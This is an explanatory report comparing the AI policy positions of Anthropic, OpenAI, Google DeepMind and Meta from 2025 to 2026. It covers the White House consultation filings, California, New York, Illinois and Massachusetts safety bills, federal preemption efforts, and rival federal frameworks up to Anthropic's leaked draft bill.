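# Anthropic's AI policy positions compared with those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

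## The four companies and what they asked of Washington in March 2025

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are four of the leading US frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2024 they have taken positions on state safety laws, whether Congress should override those laws, sales of AI chips abroad and models that anyone can download. They stated some of these positions in signed public letters, but others are known only through trade associations, campaign spending or anonymous sources. In early 2025 all four answered the same White House consultation, so it is the easiest place to start comparing them.

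### What each company sells

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models, and OpenAI sells access to the models behind ChatGPT. Both keep their strongest models closed, so customers send requests over the internet and never receive a copy of the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights (the numbers set during training), so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. In March 2025 Meta was the main American advocate of open weights, through its Llama models. It earned its money from advertising, so giving a model away cost it little. Meta has since moved partway toward closed models. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes an open series, Muse Glimmer, alongside a larger proprietary system, Muse Spark.

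Meta made Glimmer by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Meta distilled its own system, but a company can also try to distill a rival's closed model without permission by collecting its answers in bulk, which is why distillation keeps coming up in arguments about China.

Google sells closed Gemini models, releases smaller open-weight ones called Gemma, designs its own AI chips and rents out computing power through Google Cloud. Export rules therefore affect its sales directly, whereas they did not directly affect Anthropic's in 2025. Google and Amazon both hold stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) reports that until March 2025 the Justice Department wanted Google to sell all its AI investments, including its Anthropic stake, as a remedy in the search monopoly case.

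Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, but Google usually signs the policy documents. In Google's March 2025 filing, DeepMind's name appears only in the headline of a news story cited in a footnote.

### How much a stated position shows

Endorsing a specific bill is strong evidence of a company's position, because the company has publicly backed a text, annoyed the bill's opponents and can be held to its endorsement later. Open opposition is just as clear. "Support if amended" is harder to interpret. It is a formal position in which a company sends a letter listing the changes it wants and offers its support in return, as Anthropic did in 2024 with SB 1047, a California safety bill. Those changes can fix a bill's flaws or remove its main provisions, so it is hard to judge the company's position without reading the letter.

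A company's silence on an issue shows very little about its position, partly because a group it belongs to may have spoken for it. Anthropic's own filing in March 2025, for example, didn't mention copyright. Eight days later AI Progress (2025), a coalition whose members include all four companies, asked policymakers to affirm that training on publicly available works is fair use, the doctrine in US law that permits some copying without permission. The coalition also asked them to reject any new licensing scheme and to stop governments from forcing companies to disclose their datasets. Anthropic's membership doesn't prove that it agreed with every line, but it does rule out reading the company's silence as neutrality. The same applies to *FMF Response* (2025), which the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, submitted that week.

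Anonymous reports of private lobbying are the hardest to check because readers can't judge the source's motives. But ignoring them would be a mistake, because they cover the conduct companies most want to hide. They deserve more weight when several outlets report the same thing independently or when documents later support them.

A consultation filing falls somewhere in the middle, because the company signs it and makes specific requests but writes for a particular reader. In this case the reader was an administration whose vice president, J.D. Vance, had just dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in a speech in Paris. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More on Various AI Action Plans*, thought this was no reason to discount the tone. He thought OpenAI's filing went well beyond what the audience demanded, and that choosing to send it was evidence about the company. He was milder about Google's filing,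 which he considered roughly what the occasion called for, and he thought Anthropic was holding back.

### The March 2025 filings

President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan in January 2025, and on February 6 the White House science office asked the public what should go into it. The consultation closed on March 15. NITRD's official page for the consultation, *Comments Received in Response to*, lists 10,068 responses. The White House published the resulting plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), on July 23.

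Anthropic (2025) filed on March 6. OpenAI (2025) and Google, in its *Response* (2025), filed a week later. Meta did not publicize its proposals, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*. It did give a copy to the technology newsletter Platformer, which quoted from it in *America crafts an AI action plan*. After the government released all the comments on April 24, PYMNTS published a short summary in *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Meta's column in the table below is based on those two press accounts, not on its filing, so a gap there may only mean that the journalists skipped the subject. Platformer's columnist disclosed having a partner who works at Anthropic.

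Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Export controls are federal rules on which goods and technologies, here mainly AI chips, may go to which countries. The export rule in dispute that spring was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta, from Platformer and PYMNTS | Action Plan, White House |
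|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | No request | Preemption of state rules on frontier model security, for companies that join a voluntary federal partnership | Preemption of state laws that affect frontier models | Warning that differing state rules raise costs and stifle innovation | Less federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules |
| Government testing | Keep the AI Safety Institute; build national security tests; require testing if evidence of critical risk emerges | Voluntary, through one "front door" at the Commerce Department | Voluntary, with foreign governments accepting the results | Not in the press accounts | Federal evaluation of frontier models for national security risks |
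| Chip exports | Control Nvidia's H20; lower the 1,700-chip threshold for orders without a license | Keep three tiers; move more countries into the top one; drop country caps | Lighter burdens on US cloud providers; faster licensing | Not in the press accounts | Stronger enforcement; controls on more chipmaking parts |
| Open weights | Export limits on "certain model weights" | Both open and closed models | No request | No export controls on open models; federal agencies to use them | Federal support; release decisions left to developers |
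| Copyright | No request in its own name | Protect training as fair use | Protect fair use and data-mining exceptions | Executive order declaring training fair use | No mention of fair use |
| Energy | 50 extra gigawatts for AI by 2027 | National Transmission Highway Act; special zones with faster permits | Transmission and permitting reform | Not in the press accounts | Faster permitting; a larger grid |

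On energy, the three published filings differ mostly in detail. Anthropic gave the boldest number, projecting that training a single frontier model would draw about five gigawatts by 2027, and calculated a larger total from that figure. Google cited a forecast that data centers' demand for AI power would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026. OpenAI set no target in gigawatts but went furthest on method, proposing exemptions from environmental review and the use of the Defense Production Act for gas turbines and transformers. The Act lets the government put chosen orders first in line.

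The four companies also agreed on copyright, if the coalition letter is counted. OpenAI argued that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not, the race was "effectively over". Platformer reasonably called that absurd, since without fair use American developers could still get data by paying for licenses. More than 400 Hollywood figures made the same point in their own filing.

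The companies disagreed over who should check their models. OpenAI proposed that companies that chose to share information with the Commerce Department get protection from liability in return, including preemption of state rules such as SB 1047. It conceded in a footnote that only Congress could grant this. It justified the request by citing 781 AI-related bills in the states, but that count includes AI bills of every kind, while the protection it described covered only rules on frontier model security. The terms look lopsided, because a federal program that OpenAI itself called "purely voluntary and optional" would replace a binding state rule.

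Google asked for preemption without offering a similar trade. It supported federal evaluations in areas where the government has special expertise, such as biological and nuclear risks. It wanted other countries to accept the tests a company had done with its home government, so that one round of testing would cover every market. It also asked that developers not be liable when customers misuse a model, and it opposed disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets.

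Anthropic, by contrast, wrote that developers like itself should have to test their systems if evidence showed critical national security risks, and that the government first needed the staff, classified computing and test methods to gather such evidence. As evidence of its own, it reported that its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons work, and that R1, a free model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had answered most of the weapons questions Anthropic put to it. Anthropic considered the matter urgent because it expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners as soon as late 2026 or 2027.

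This request is still conditional, and softer than critics wanted. *The White House AI Action Plan* (Brakel, 2025) is a talk by the policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. It criticized AI companies for equating regulation with surrender to China and for pushing preemption, and named Anthropic alongside DeepMind and Microsoft. Judging by the March filing, that criticism fits Google much better than Anthropic, which used China as an argument for controlling chips and did not ask for preemption.

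The companies differed most on chip exports. Anthropic wanted rules tighter than the Diffusion Rule, which let buyers in its middle tier of countries order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review. Anthropic feared that smugglers would exploit this allowance, but it didn't propose a new threshold. It also wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with Washington before they could host data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. Finally, it asked for controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for sale to China. The H20 is weaker than the H100 for initial training but very good at generating text, which newer training methods need in large amounts.

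Google, itself a cloud provider, complained instead that the Diffusion Rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers. OpenAI took a middle position, proposing to keep the tiers but let far more countries into the top one, and possibly to extend the ban on exports to China to cover chips for large-scale text generation. That description seems to fit the H20, though OpenAI never named it.

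Google's and Anthropic's requests fit their commercial interests in some ways. Google sells computing abroad, and Anthropic competes with Chinese models and sold no chips. But Anthropic was also asking for limits on the foreign business of Google and Amazon, two of its own investors, so commercial interest can't be the whole explanation.

Meta spent most of its filing on open weights. It argued that export controls on open models would take the United States out of the race and let DeepSeek set the world's standard. Platformer noted that the filing did not mention that researchers had already used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. Anthropic's request for export limits on some model weights conflicted directly with Meta's position. Google did not address the subject, even though it publishes open-weight models itself.

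### What the Action Plan gave them

Meta did best on its main subject, open-weight models. The White House endorsed them as valuable to startups, researchers and American influence abroad, and left developers to decide whether to release weights. Meta had argued for much the same position, but so had others, including the French developer Mistral, so nobody can say whose filing influenced the White House.

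OpenAI and Google got only part of what they wanted on state laws. The White House told agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI money, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state rules interfered with its powers. But it also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation. These measures fall well short of preemption, which would have required Congress to act.

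The companies got nothing on fair use, an omission that Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* called a surprising snub to the industry. They did better on energy. Lai (2025) reported in *White House Unveils Sweeping AI Action Plan to Boost Development* that the plan included faster permits and looser environmental standards for AI infrastructure. The administration had already withdrawn the Diffusion Rule on exports in May. The plan's own export proposals, according to PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*, included chips that can verify their location, closer monitoring of sales, and controls on components of chipmaking machines. These proposals all lean toward Anthropic's position.

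Anthropic responded on the day the plan was published with *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*. It welcomed the measures on energy, federal use of AI and government testing, but objected to the administration's recent reversal allowing Nvidia to sell the H20 to China, which it said would make up for China's shortage of AI chips. It also wanted a national requirement that developers report publicly on their safety testing. Anthropic now took a position on state AI laws, which its March filing had lacked. It preferred a single national standard but, as long as the federal government failed to act, opposed stopping states from passing their own protections. It called the moratorium, a proposal in Congress to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, too blunt.

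OpenAI praised the plan more briefly. In an October 2025 filing, OpenAI (2025) said it was pleased that the plan recognized how critical AI is to the national interest. The filing went to the same White House office that had run the consultation, so some politeness was to be expected. Google's and Meta's reactions to the plan are harder to document.

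## State safety laws from California to Massachusetts

Before Anthropic defended the states' right to regulate AI in July 2025, it had already negotiated at length over California's SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener introduced that bill in 2024 to prevent catastrophes caused by the most capable models. The companies still use many of the arguments they made about it.

### SB 1047: California, 2024

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered versions fine-tuned, or trained further, at a cost of more than $10 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks*. Developers would have had to publish a safety framework describing how they test for and limit catastrophic risks, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state.

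The fight was mostly about liability. The bill tied a developer's liability for damage to the quality of its safety framework, so a company with a careless plan would do worse in court after a disaster. Early drafts also let the attorney general sue over poor precautions before any harm occurred, and created a state agency to oversee frontier models. Supporters wanted early enforcement because penalties after a catastrophe couldn't undo the damage. Opponents worried that officials would second-guess engineers about risks nobody yet knew how to measure.

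Anthropic largely agreed with the opponents on this point. In its "support if amended" letter of July 2024, it asked Wiener to remove most enforcement before harm occurred, drop the planned agency and rely on the threat of liability afterward. Wiener accepted much of this in August. The amended bill dropped the agency and required developers to take "reasonable care" rather than give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The state could seek fines only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat, though it could still ask a court to order a company to comply.

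Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now likely outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. He expected serious misuse of AI to become possible within one to three years, but still thought parts of the bill were too prescriptive and the regulators' powers too broad. Anthropic's support was lukewarm, and it had helped weaken the bill. But the amended bill still contained audits, published frameworks and liability, and the other three companies opposed even that version.

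OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they raise questions of national security. He wrote that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that SB 1047 might drive companies out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision and wanted to leave the matter to a Congress that had done nothing. He dismissed the warning about departures as a "tired argument", because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based.

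Wiener had the stronger argument, though OpenAI's preference for federal rules wasn't new. As CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, OpenAI had advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, which would have been stricter than anything in SB 1047. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, pointed to the company's earlier public support for regulation and accused it of scare tactics.

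Google objected that some of the duties were not technically feasible and that the bill could punish developers who had acted responsibly. Meta's main concern was open-weight models. A developer can't control what people do with a model once they have downloaded it, so Meta argued that liability for later misuse would discourage companies from releasing weights. It also objected that the bill relied on safety standards that didn't exist yet. The fine-tuning threshold partly addressed Meta's concern about liability, since anyone who spent over $10 million modifying an open model would become responsible for the result. It did not cover cheaper modifications, which are the most common.

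Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, when smaller models used in risky settings could be just as dangerous.

### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Newsom then asked a group of academics and industry experts for recommendations, and in 2025 Wiener returned with SB 53, which dropped the liability rules and concentrated on disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger. The law protects employees who report dangers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier draft required outside audits from 2030, but legislators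 removed that requirement to satisfy opponents.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three weeks before Newsom signed it. As in July, it would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. It also argued that a legal duty would stop companies from cutting back their voluntary disclosures under competitive pressure. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* called Anthropic the first large AI company to back the bill. Anthropic had little to lose by endorsing the bill, since it already published most of what SB 53 requires. OpenAI and Google also published safety frameworks, but neither endorsed the bill.

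OpenAI had written to Newsom in August without naming SB 53. It asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have let developers choose another regime in place of much of a binding state law. Google and Meta left open opposition to trade associations such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, whose positions are weaker evidence of what each company wanted. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it a positive step and OpenAI welcomed it as a route to harmonized rules.

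New York's RAISE Act was tougher when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Kiowa County Press' *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* puts the threshold for such harm at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to match California's law. She signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to changes that largely aligned it with California's, though it kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result.

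### Illinois, 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic clashed most sharply in Illinois, over a bill called SB 3444. It would have shielded developers from liability for mass deaths or huge financial losses if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, one way to qualify was to sign an agreement giving a federal agency access to the developer's models for research and evaluation. The agency could publish what it learned about the released models.

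OpenAI had offered the White House a similar trade in March 2025. It said the Illinois bill, SB 3444, would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill because it thought transparency should come with accountability, not replace it. It supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which required plans for public safety and child protection and outside audits of those plans.

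Anthropic had the stronger argument. Publishing a report costs a large developer very little, while liability for a catastrophe is one of the few things that could make it spend heavily on prevention. Some limit on liability is defensible, since no company could pay for a disaster that killed thousands, but SB 3444 did not require developers to carry insurance or pay into a fund in return.

Illinois then passed a different bill, SB 315, and this time both companies testified in support, according to Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. OpenAI again presented the bill as a step toward a national standard. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. SB 315 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and also to undergo a yearly third-party audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. According to Tokmakov's *The State AI Law War* (2026),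 the audits start on January 1, 2028, and fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Massachusetts, 2026

A company with a weak safety framework can pass a third-party audit by following that framework perfectly. Massachusetts senators tried to close this gap by adding a requirement for independent evaluation, an outside assessment of the catastrophic risks of the models themselves. The requirement is part of a $575 million economic development package that the Senate passed on July 24, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

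Press reports give the interval between evaluations as either four months or six because there are two texts. The Senate amendment, Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), requires an evaluation at least every 120 days. A House amendment from Representative Cusack of Braintree, Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, sets the interval at 180 days. The Senate text also sets a 180-day interval, but for the risk report that each developer must write about its own models.

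Both texts give evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and unredacted documents, and require evaluators to publish their findings. The Senate version also requires them to assess how far the models can automate AI research, which might bring new dangers sooner. The House version bars evaluators from taking a job with the developer for a year afterward. It also covers any frontier developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, even one that earns almost nothing.

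Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that Anthropic backed the Senate text and called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI preferred a version of the Illinois law. On July 15, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, named three elements that OpenAI wanted every state to share in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. He did not mention Massachusetts, but he warned states against highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better. That warning applies to most of what the Senate passed nine days later.

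OpenAI objected directly to the Massachusetts bill in letters of August 18 and 19 to the negotiating committee and Senator Barry Finegold, summarized in Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). The company asked Massachusetts to copy Illinois and warned against "fragmented oversight". Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. OpenAI also said the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks lawmakers fear.

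The worry about delay looks overstated. The Senate's evaluations are scheduled by date and need not come before a release, and Ryan notes that the state could not use the findings to halt development. Some delay is still possible, because the evaluations would take up the time of safety staff who are also needed for releases.

Google's position is harder to assess because PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which relays reporting by The Information, lists Google among the opponents without giving its reasons or citing a public letter. The same article lists two safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, on Anthropic's side.

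In early December the bill was still in conference, where House and Senate negotiators settle on one text. Governor Maura Healey's original proposal did not include the AI rules, and in August the House had not agreed to them. Bills that don't reach Healey by January 5, 2027, expire, and the House majority leader doubted that the Legislature would finish all 13 then outstanding (Lisinski, 2026, *Lower your expectations*). On December 3, lawmakers were no more certain of finishing them (Lisinski, 2026, *Amid legislative freeze, annual spending bill is already one of the latest*).

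### One developer's year under three sets of rules

This example assumes that Massachusetts enacts the Senate text unchanged. A hypothetical developer with $2 billion in revenue releases new frontier models in March and September 2028. It publishes its first Massachusetts risk report of the year on January 10 and meets every other requirement on the last permitted day. When several states impose the same duty, the table lists it under the first state to do so.

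| Date in 2028 | What the developer must do | State |
|---|---|---|
| January 10 | Publish a risk report | Massachusetts |
| February 9 | Begin an independent evaluation, within 30 days of the risk report | Massachusetts |
| March | Publish a transparency report with the new model | California |
| June 8 | Begin another evaluation, 120 days after the last | Massachusetts |
| July 8 | Publish an updated risk report, 180 days after the last | Massachusetts |
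| August 7 | Begin another evaluation, within 30 days of the update | Massachusetts |
| September | Publish a transparency report with the new model | California |
| December 5 | Begin another evaluation, 120 days after the last | Massachusetts |
| Every three months | Send the state a summary of risks from models in internal use | California |
| Once in the year | Undergo a third-party audit | Illinois |

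The developer must also keep its safety framework up to date and undergo a separate Massachusetts audit, which the same firm could probably do alongside the Illinois one. California allows 15 days to report a serious incident but Illinois allows only 72 hours, so in practice the Illinois deadline applies.

The developer in this example needs four evaluations a year, rather than the three that a 120-day interval suggests. Each risk report, due every 180 days, triggers an evaluation, and the developer needs another between reports because the gap is longer than the 120-day limit. The company could reduce the total to three by publishing a risk report every 120 days. The drafters may not have intended this, and the negotiators could fix it by giving both duties the same interval.

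California's requirements add little work for a company that already does most of what they require, and most of the new work would come from Massachusetts. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 almost two weeks before the law took effect.

### Raising the bar or reverse federalism

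In July 2026 Politico described these fights as a contest between two strategies. According to Tokmakov's summary of its account, Anthropic backs a stricter law in each successive state. OpenAI wants states to pass matching laws that become a national standard in practice, an approach it calls reverse federalism.

Anthropic's case rests on how fast the models are improving. Its head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting are no longer enough for the strongest models. If that is right, freezing the rules at California's 2025 level would be a mistake, and states can raise them much faster than Congress can. The record supports this, since state law went from self-reporting to mandatory audits in about ten months. As state law changed, OpenAI went from wanting New York to match California, which had no audit requirement in 2025, to counting audits among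 the essentials of a common standard by July 2026. However, Anthropic thinks that only the federal government should be able to block the release of an unsafe model.

The best argument for reverse federalism is that reconciling different state rules takes scarce safety staff away from work on the models. Federal evaluators also have better classified information about weapons than any state attorney general. Lehane adds that Congress will find it easier to write a national law if the large states have already agreed on one. Uniformity has also helped bills pass, since OpenAI supported the Illinois audits partly because they fitted its plan.

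Critics doubt that OpenAI wants the states to lead. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, points out that OpenAI's president helps fund a super PAC trying to override state AI laws. Anthropic faces suspicion too. WIRED raises the possibility that strict rules will burden Anthropic's future competitors, naming Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral as startups that might eventually cross the revenue threshold. Fernandez replied that it's hard to imagine a startup earning $500 million a year. That answer is weak for companies that have raised billions, but those companies could also afford to comply.

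Compliance costs are therefore a modest objection for the largest developers, but smaller companies may face them indirectly. Tokmakov, a lawyer who advises businesses that build on these models, expects corporate customers to start demanding similar risk documents and outside checks from ordinary software suppliers.

The shortage of evaluators is a more serious problem for Massachusetts. If the law covered five developers on the schedule above, they would need about 20 evaluations a year from people who understand biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research and are financially independent of the company they evaluate. Few organizations can do this work. Anthropic largely concedes this in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where it calls on governments and industry to increase the supply of evaluators through standards, funding and access to models.

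The Senate text gives the attorney general the job of setting standards for evaluators, and it lets a developer divide an evaluation among several specialists. But the attorney general has a year after the law takes effect to produce a plan, while evaluations could begin as early as January 1, 2027, so companies would be hiring evaluators before anyone had decided who was qualified. The House amendment would help somewhat by starting evaluations on July 1, 2027, but a 2028 start, which Illinois chose for its audits, would give the attorney general time to set the standards first.

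## Federal law and the override of state rules

Congress could override every state law described above. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, without putting any federal safety rules in their place.

### The 2025 moratorium

The House attached this moratorium to President Trump's tax bill. Republicans were passing the bill through budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but excludes measures unrelated to the federal budget. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), states that enforced AI regulations would lose federal broadband money under his version. A late revision let states keep "tech-neutral" laws that also affect AI, such as general consumer protection rules.

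Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025), which also reported that the lobbying had angered White House staff. Anthropic declined to comment, but Amodei confirmed the position six days later in a New York Times op-ed. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported that he called the motives behind the moratorium understandable, since inconsistent state laws could be a burden, but objected that it would keep states from acting and offer no national plan.

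OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Cruz at a hearing in May that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules, PBS reported. That is an argument for one national standard, but not an endorsement of ten years without state enforcement.

Google and Meta left the public argument for a 10-year ban on state AI rules to others. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were pressing the Senate to pass the ban. The head of INCOMPAS, a trade association whose members include all four companies, openly lobbied for it. None of the four would comment to the Financial Times, according to AppleInsider. The evidence is somewhat stronger for Meta than for Google, because Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override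 State Laws* (2025) separately described the ban as a top priority for Meta.

Cruz tried to save the provision by agreeing with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican opponent, to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws. That deal collapsed during the final night of voting, according to Inside Privacy. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* credits the amendment to Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted to drop the measure once the deal had failed. But the provision was already at risk, because at least four Republican senators had told Bloomberg a week earlier that they had reservations, and the party could lose only three votes and still pass the tax bill.

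### The December 2025 executive order

Trump then tried to bypass Congress with an executive order of December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order could not repeal state laws, so it directed federal agencies to oppose them. It told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Tech Policy Press notes that the final version spared child safety laws, certain data center laws and rules on how state governments buy and use AI.

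OpenAI and Google led months of industry lobbying before the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). This claim comes from news reporting, not from a position either company signed. Anthropic's clearest response to the White House campaign came in June 2026, when the company said Congress should leave state laws alone unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

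### The June 2026 proposals

OpenAI published its plan first, on June 2. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is a large change from the "purely voluntary" federal partnership the company had proposed in March 2025. It would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. Developers would also need a yearly third-party audit and periodic technical assessments by CAISI-certified organizations.

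CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block it. The developer would make the final decision and publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects companies from indefinite delays, but Congress could disable the system by underfunding CAISI.

Anthropic (2026) released its Advanced AI Framework the same month, as the detailed part of its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These developers would test their own models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. At least one independent evaluator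 would then examine the models and unredacted risk reports and publish its own assessment.

Anthropic wanted the government to have some way to stop a dangerous model but left Congress to choose among several options. Under the strictest option, an agency could ban a developer's further releases until it corrected a violation, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use. The agency could act if the developer had skipped a required evaluation, if the evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. Under a milder one, the agency would have to ask a court to impose the restrictions.

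If a test showed that a new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon despite its safeguards, the government would probably know before the release under OpenAI's plan, but could only advise against releasing the model. Under Anthropic's plan, the government could intervene, but possibly after the release, because the plan requires regular outside evaluations rather than one before every launch. A law that combined OpenAI's timing with Anthropic's enforcement would be better than either plan.

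Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the preemption proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic came with conditions. OpenAI wanted Congress to build on the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override state laws on the same frontier risks, leaving states in control of matters such as youth protection and energy. Anthropic was stricter, requiring the federal law to match or exceed the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. Even then, it wanted the law to displace state rules only on the specific functions the law took over, with any ambiguity resolved in favor of the states.

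Anthropic and OpenAI had moved closer together on liability. Anthropic said that complying with federal rules should not give a company immunity under state law. OpenAI now opposed "blanket safe harbors", which is somewhat inconsistent with its support earlier in the year for the Illinois bill limiting liability for mass deaths.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, after circulating a draft that Lehane called a productive step forward. In September, Senators Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and would override state AI laws. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the government could block an unsafe model, and the company could then challenge the decision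 in court.

### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require the government to win in court before it could block anything, which reverses the order in the Senate plan. The table compares the bill with the two June proposals.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | Anthropic's draft bill |
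|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI before release, plus certified outside assessors | The developer, plus at least one independent evaluator | Independent evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | Nobody but the developer | A federal agency, directly or through a court | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| Grounds for blocking | None | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
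| State laws overridden | Those on the same frontier risks | Only those on functions that a strong federal law takes over | Frontier AI laws, plus state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
| State laws kept | Youth protection, energy, the environment and education | Everything else, including liability claims | Child protection, whistleblower and common-law liability rules |

The draft's evaluators could take payment from the companies they assessed, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce. Commerce would then have to prove its case to a judge who owed no deference to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to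 the developer, its users and the public.

Safety advocates who usually side with Anthropic criticized the draft. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had backed the same Massachusetts bill as Anthropic, pointed out that the draft did not likewise instruct the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would set standards for evaluators. Without standards, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding review. Hashim considered Anthropic's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

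Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces and disputes his answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

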